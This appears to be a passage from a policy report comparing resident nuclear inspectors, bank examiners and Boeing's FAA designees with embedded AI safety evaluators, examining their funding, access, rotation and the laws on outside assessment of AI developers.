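The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. The commission hires the inspectors and decides where they work. Plant owners pay for the system through fees, because Congress requires the commission to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, but an owner cannot withhold pay from an inspector it dislikes. This arrangement is close to Gujarat's central pool, and it shows that an industry can fund its own inspection without companies paying their inspectors directly.

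Federal rules also require the owner to give a resident inspector office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and radiation safety. Altman promised this kind of access, but OpenAI's assessors did not get it. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless she asks them to.

The commission normally moves a resident inspector after no more than seven years at one site. That is long enough to learn a complicated plant, but also to make friends there and put children through the local school. A plant usually has at least two inspectors. If the commission staggers their start dates by three and a half years, one is always in the first half of her stay, so an experienced inspector works beside a newer one who still asks basic questions.

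These rules did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a thin lining to hold in the pressurised coolant. The commission's own review found that inspectors had known about some of the symptoms, including clogged filters and fouled air coolers, but had not recognised what they meant.

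The commission's inspector general criticised a different part of the agency, its headquarters. In late 2001, senior staff there had considered ordering the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until February. The inspector general concluded that they had done so largely to limit the cost to the owner. Limiting how long inspectors stay at a site would not have changed that decision, because headquarters made it.

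### Examiners in New York banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, places teams of examiners inside them. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, and a culture at the New York Fed that valued consensus and made people afraid to speak up. One employee told him they had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

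Beim's findings are the clearest sign here that examiners can become dependent on banks that neither choose them nor pay their salaries. The findings are weaker evidence about the effect of length of stay, because three weeks is a short time. New examiners may have learned deference from their colleagues at the Fed. If so, frequent rotation would make little difference, since every newcomer would join the same colleagues. Beim recommended hiring people who were willing to disagree and encouraging them to do so.

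Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and they dismissed her after seven months. The New York Fed denied punishing her for the finding. A court dismissed her lawsuit because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so it did not decide whose account was right. In 2014, ProPublica and This American Life published her secret recordings of supervisors discussing how firmly to confront a bank.

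Examiners may also hope to work for the banks they examine. Federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job with a bank they have recently supervised, and in 2016 the Federal Reserve extended the restriction to more of its staff. The wait reduces the incentive to be lenient, but it does not stop former examiners from getting help from friends still at the regulator. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner working at Goldman obtained confidential supervisory information from someone still at the Fed. Goldman paid New York's state regulator $50 million over the episode in 2015, and the Federal Reserve fined it another $36.3 million in 2016.

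### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

In US aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing appoint some of its own employees to check designs and aircraft on the agency's behalf. These employees have full access and know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays and promotes them. They are an embedded unit only in a weak sense, since their outside tie is a legal duty to the FAA.

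Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld important information. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey predates the crashes but cannot show that pressure caused them.

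Congress kept the arrangement because the FAA lacked the staff and expertise to do the work itself. A law passed in December 2020 required the agency to approve the individual employees, let them contact FAA advisers directly, and prohibited managers from interfering with them. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had made retaliation harder but not impossible. The FAA let Boeing resume issuing some safety certificates for individual aircraft in September 2025, in alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The agency could use that schedule to study whether its own inspectors find more defects than Boeing's, a comparison much like Gujarat's repeat measurements.

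### Who pays the AI assessors

AI assessors are further from their hosts than Boeing's employees are, but their funding varies a great deal.

| Assessor | Main source of money | Payment for embedded work | Other tie to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors and foundations | No fee from AI companies; free use of models | Needs developers to keep inviting it |
| Apollo | Investors, contracts and some philanthropy | Usually asks for the market rate | Sells tools for monitoring AI agents |
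| Transluce | Nonprofit funding | OpenAI supplies computing power; fee — | OpenAI approves its staff |
| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic | — | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| Accenture | Consulting | Anthropic pays | Promotes Anthropic's products to businesses |

A dash marks a detail that the published accounts leave out.

Accenture has the most obvious conflict. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, while arguing that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic admitted the problem with the payment, but according to NPR, neither company's press release acknowledged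 that Accenture also helps to sell Anthropic's tools. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published minimum conditions for independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three of them: AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, unless its work promoting Anthropic's products is too small to count as significant.

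METR comes closest to meeting all three. It lists foundations, pooled funds, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute among its backers, and earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office. CNBC reports that by August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR did not charge OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. It now refuses all gifts from employees of the leading developers.

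Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to METR, and its main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment in Anthropic. Such overlaps are common because a small group of wealthy people, worried about AI before most others were, financed both safety research and a company that promised to be careful. A donor with shares in Anthropic could gain from a lenient report on Anthropic or a harsh one on OpenAI. Readers therefore have a reason to want to know who METR's donors are, but such ties are much weaker than a contract that the assessed company can cancel.

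According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for fair market value for its evaluations, refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules work well for a single assessment but do less about the hope of future work, because a client can reward a mild report with another contract even if the first fee was unconditional.

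Apollo's business has also changed since it began with a start-up grant (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*). In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors but commits to a social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it was building a separate product arm to sell safety tools, starting with monitors for coding agents, and would give priority to companies at the forefront of developing or using such agents. Its best customers could therefore be the companies it evaluates. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved two board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders, although the second seat will exist only when the board grows. Directors can object to a bad contract, but they may never find out that an assessor has softened the wording of an evaluation.

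Anthropic invested in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, so OpenAI's main rival owns part of one of its assessors. According to a report in The Information, relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. If the report is true, the refusal is unusually strong evidence that Goodfire values its independence, though it may expect another offer. This conflict of interest matters less for Goodfire than it would for Apollo, because Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

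### Access as a kind of payment

An assessor who takes no money from the host still depends on it for access. METR could not do its most valuable work without unreleased models and internal records, and its reputation depends on that work. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this access, along with free computing, gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

The Hugging Face investigation shows how such an incentive can affect a report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents affected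 how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. No fee was involved, so any softening came from the host's power to choose whom it lets in.

METR and Redwood deserve credit for saying so, and their reasoning is defensible. A slightly gentler report that leads to ten more investigations could do more for safety than a blunt one that leads to none. But the same argument can be made for every later report. Readers also cannot tell how much gentler the report became, because they have no version written by someone who never expected to return.

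OpenAI chose its four assessors and must also approve individual members of Transluce's team. It has a legitimate reason to check for security risks, but a company that can reject people without explanation can also keep out someone who asks awkward questions. Transluce could limit that power by publishing how many people it proposed and how many OpenAI rejected, without naming them. The published accounts do not describe how much say OpenAI has over who is on Apollo's or METR's team.

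The host also controls how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and got four, according to NPR. AEF-1, the standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, estimates that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only decide which terms they will accept. Kokotajlo also holds one of the reserved seats on Apollo's board, so he has some responsibility for which terms Apollo accepts.

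AEF-1 includes questions about conflicts of interest, and several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. It is the closest the field has to a common disclosure rule, although the chair of the group behind it is also head of governance at Transluce, which reports under it. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it does not make the assessor less dependent. If every qualified assessor has a conflict, readers also have no independent one to rely on instead.

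### Contact, rotation and trade secrets

Transluce's and Apollo's pilots are short enough that prolonged contact between assessors and their hosts is not yet a serious problem. The larger problem is probably that assessors leave before they understand the systems. If the companies make these placements permanent, they will need a rule on how long each person can stay.

A seven-year limit on tenure would make little sense in a field where models change completely within one or two years. But constant replacement would suit a company with something to hide, because newcomers do not know what last year's records looked like. A developer and its evaluators could instead replace half the team each year, so that every member serves two years and always works alongside someone newer or more experienced. They could also send a few findings to a colleague who has never worked at the company. This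 would test for capture directly, whereas a tenure limit is based on the assumption that capture sets in after a certain time.

Replacing the whole organisation may reduce evaluators' freedom to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides get to know each other. The firms with the fewest ties to Anthropic therefore have the least freedom to publish. A company with this policy that changed its evaluator every two years could keep requiring approval of every evaluator's reports.

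The published arrangements seem to include no cooling-off periods. Apollo's norms, for example, set no waiting period before an assessor may take a job with a company she has assessed. AI companies pay very well and recruit from a small group of researchers, so the temptation is at least as strong as in banking. A one-year ban like the bank examiners' would help, but young researchers may refuse to become assessors if it shuts them out of the best jobs. The evaluator could pay them during the wait, if its donors agreed to fund this.

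AI companies have their own reason to want limits on assessors' movement, since they fear assessors will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that two measures under discussion in October were to have company employees watch embedded teams as they worked, or to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

It is reasonable for the second measure to stop one researcher from reading OpenAI's and Anthropic's training code on the same day. If it covered the whole organisation, METR would have to leave one of the two companies, which would make it more dependent on the other. The public would also lose an assessor that can recognise when one company has solved a problem that the other calls impossible. METR could protect most secrets by keeping separate teams that do not share files, though its managers would still need to see both sets of findings.

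Observers who sit in on assessors' interviews protect secrets, but engineers are less likely to mention a mistake while a colleague from the security team is listening. After the October dismissals, they may not mention it at all. A company could instead protect its files by recording what assessors open and copy on its devices, and keep the interviews private.

### When the law requires an outside check

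Under the present agreements, a developer can refuse a request or end an assessment and lose only some goodwill. A law can make refusal an offence, let an agency choose the assessor, and let a court settle disputes about access, but few audit laws do all three. An *audit duty* requires a company to have someone examine particular claims or records at intervals, while *access from within* lets outsiders work on the premises and look for problems that nobody listed in advance.

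In September, NPR reported that no law required outside evaluation of advanced AI models or determined how extensive it should be. Illinois's SB 315, on independent audits of large developers, may be an exception. But an audit requirement would not by itself entitle an auditor to a desk, unlisted records or private conversations with staff. A statute has to grant those rights separately, as the nuclear rules do.

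California's governor signed two bills on outside assessment of AI in September 2026. According to CNBC, one sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. These correspond to SB 813 and AB 1405. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. The bills determine who can verify a company's claims and under what rules, but as CNBC describes them, neither requires a developer to admit assessors to its offices or give them employee-level access.

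A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also relies on licensed verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom proposed the idea and helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for income and start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing may not be enough to prevent this. In Gujarat, auditors were officially accredited and audits were compulsory, yet under the old rules the auditors still passed most of the plants that broke the particulate limit. A law that requires an audit but lets the company choose and pay the auditor would recreate those conditions, so the government would also have to assign auditors, collect the fees or check a sample of the work.

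The European Union goes further on evaluation, although, as NPR notes, the AI Act itself does not oblige every large developer to hire an outside evaluator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. Under the code, evaluators should also get enough time, access and information, with 20 business days given as an example of enough time.

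These terms call for outside evaluation but not for access from inside the company. An evaluator could meet them by working remotely on a model with its safeguards removed, and the company still chooses the evaluator. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in another way that it complies with the law.

The European Commission has a stronger power under the act itself. It can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do this for it, and require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can face a fine. The experts would answer to the Commission and would not need the company to invite them again. But this power is for particular investigations, mainly when a company's documents are insufficient or there is reason to suspect a serious risk. It does not place outside staff inside the company beforehand, where they might notice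 signs of such a risk.
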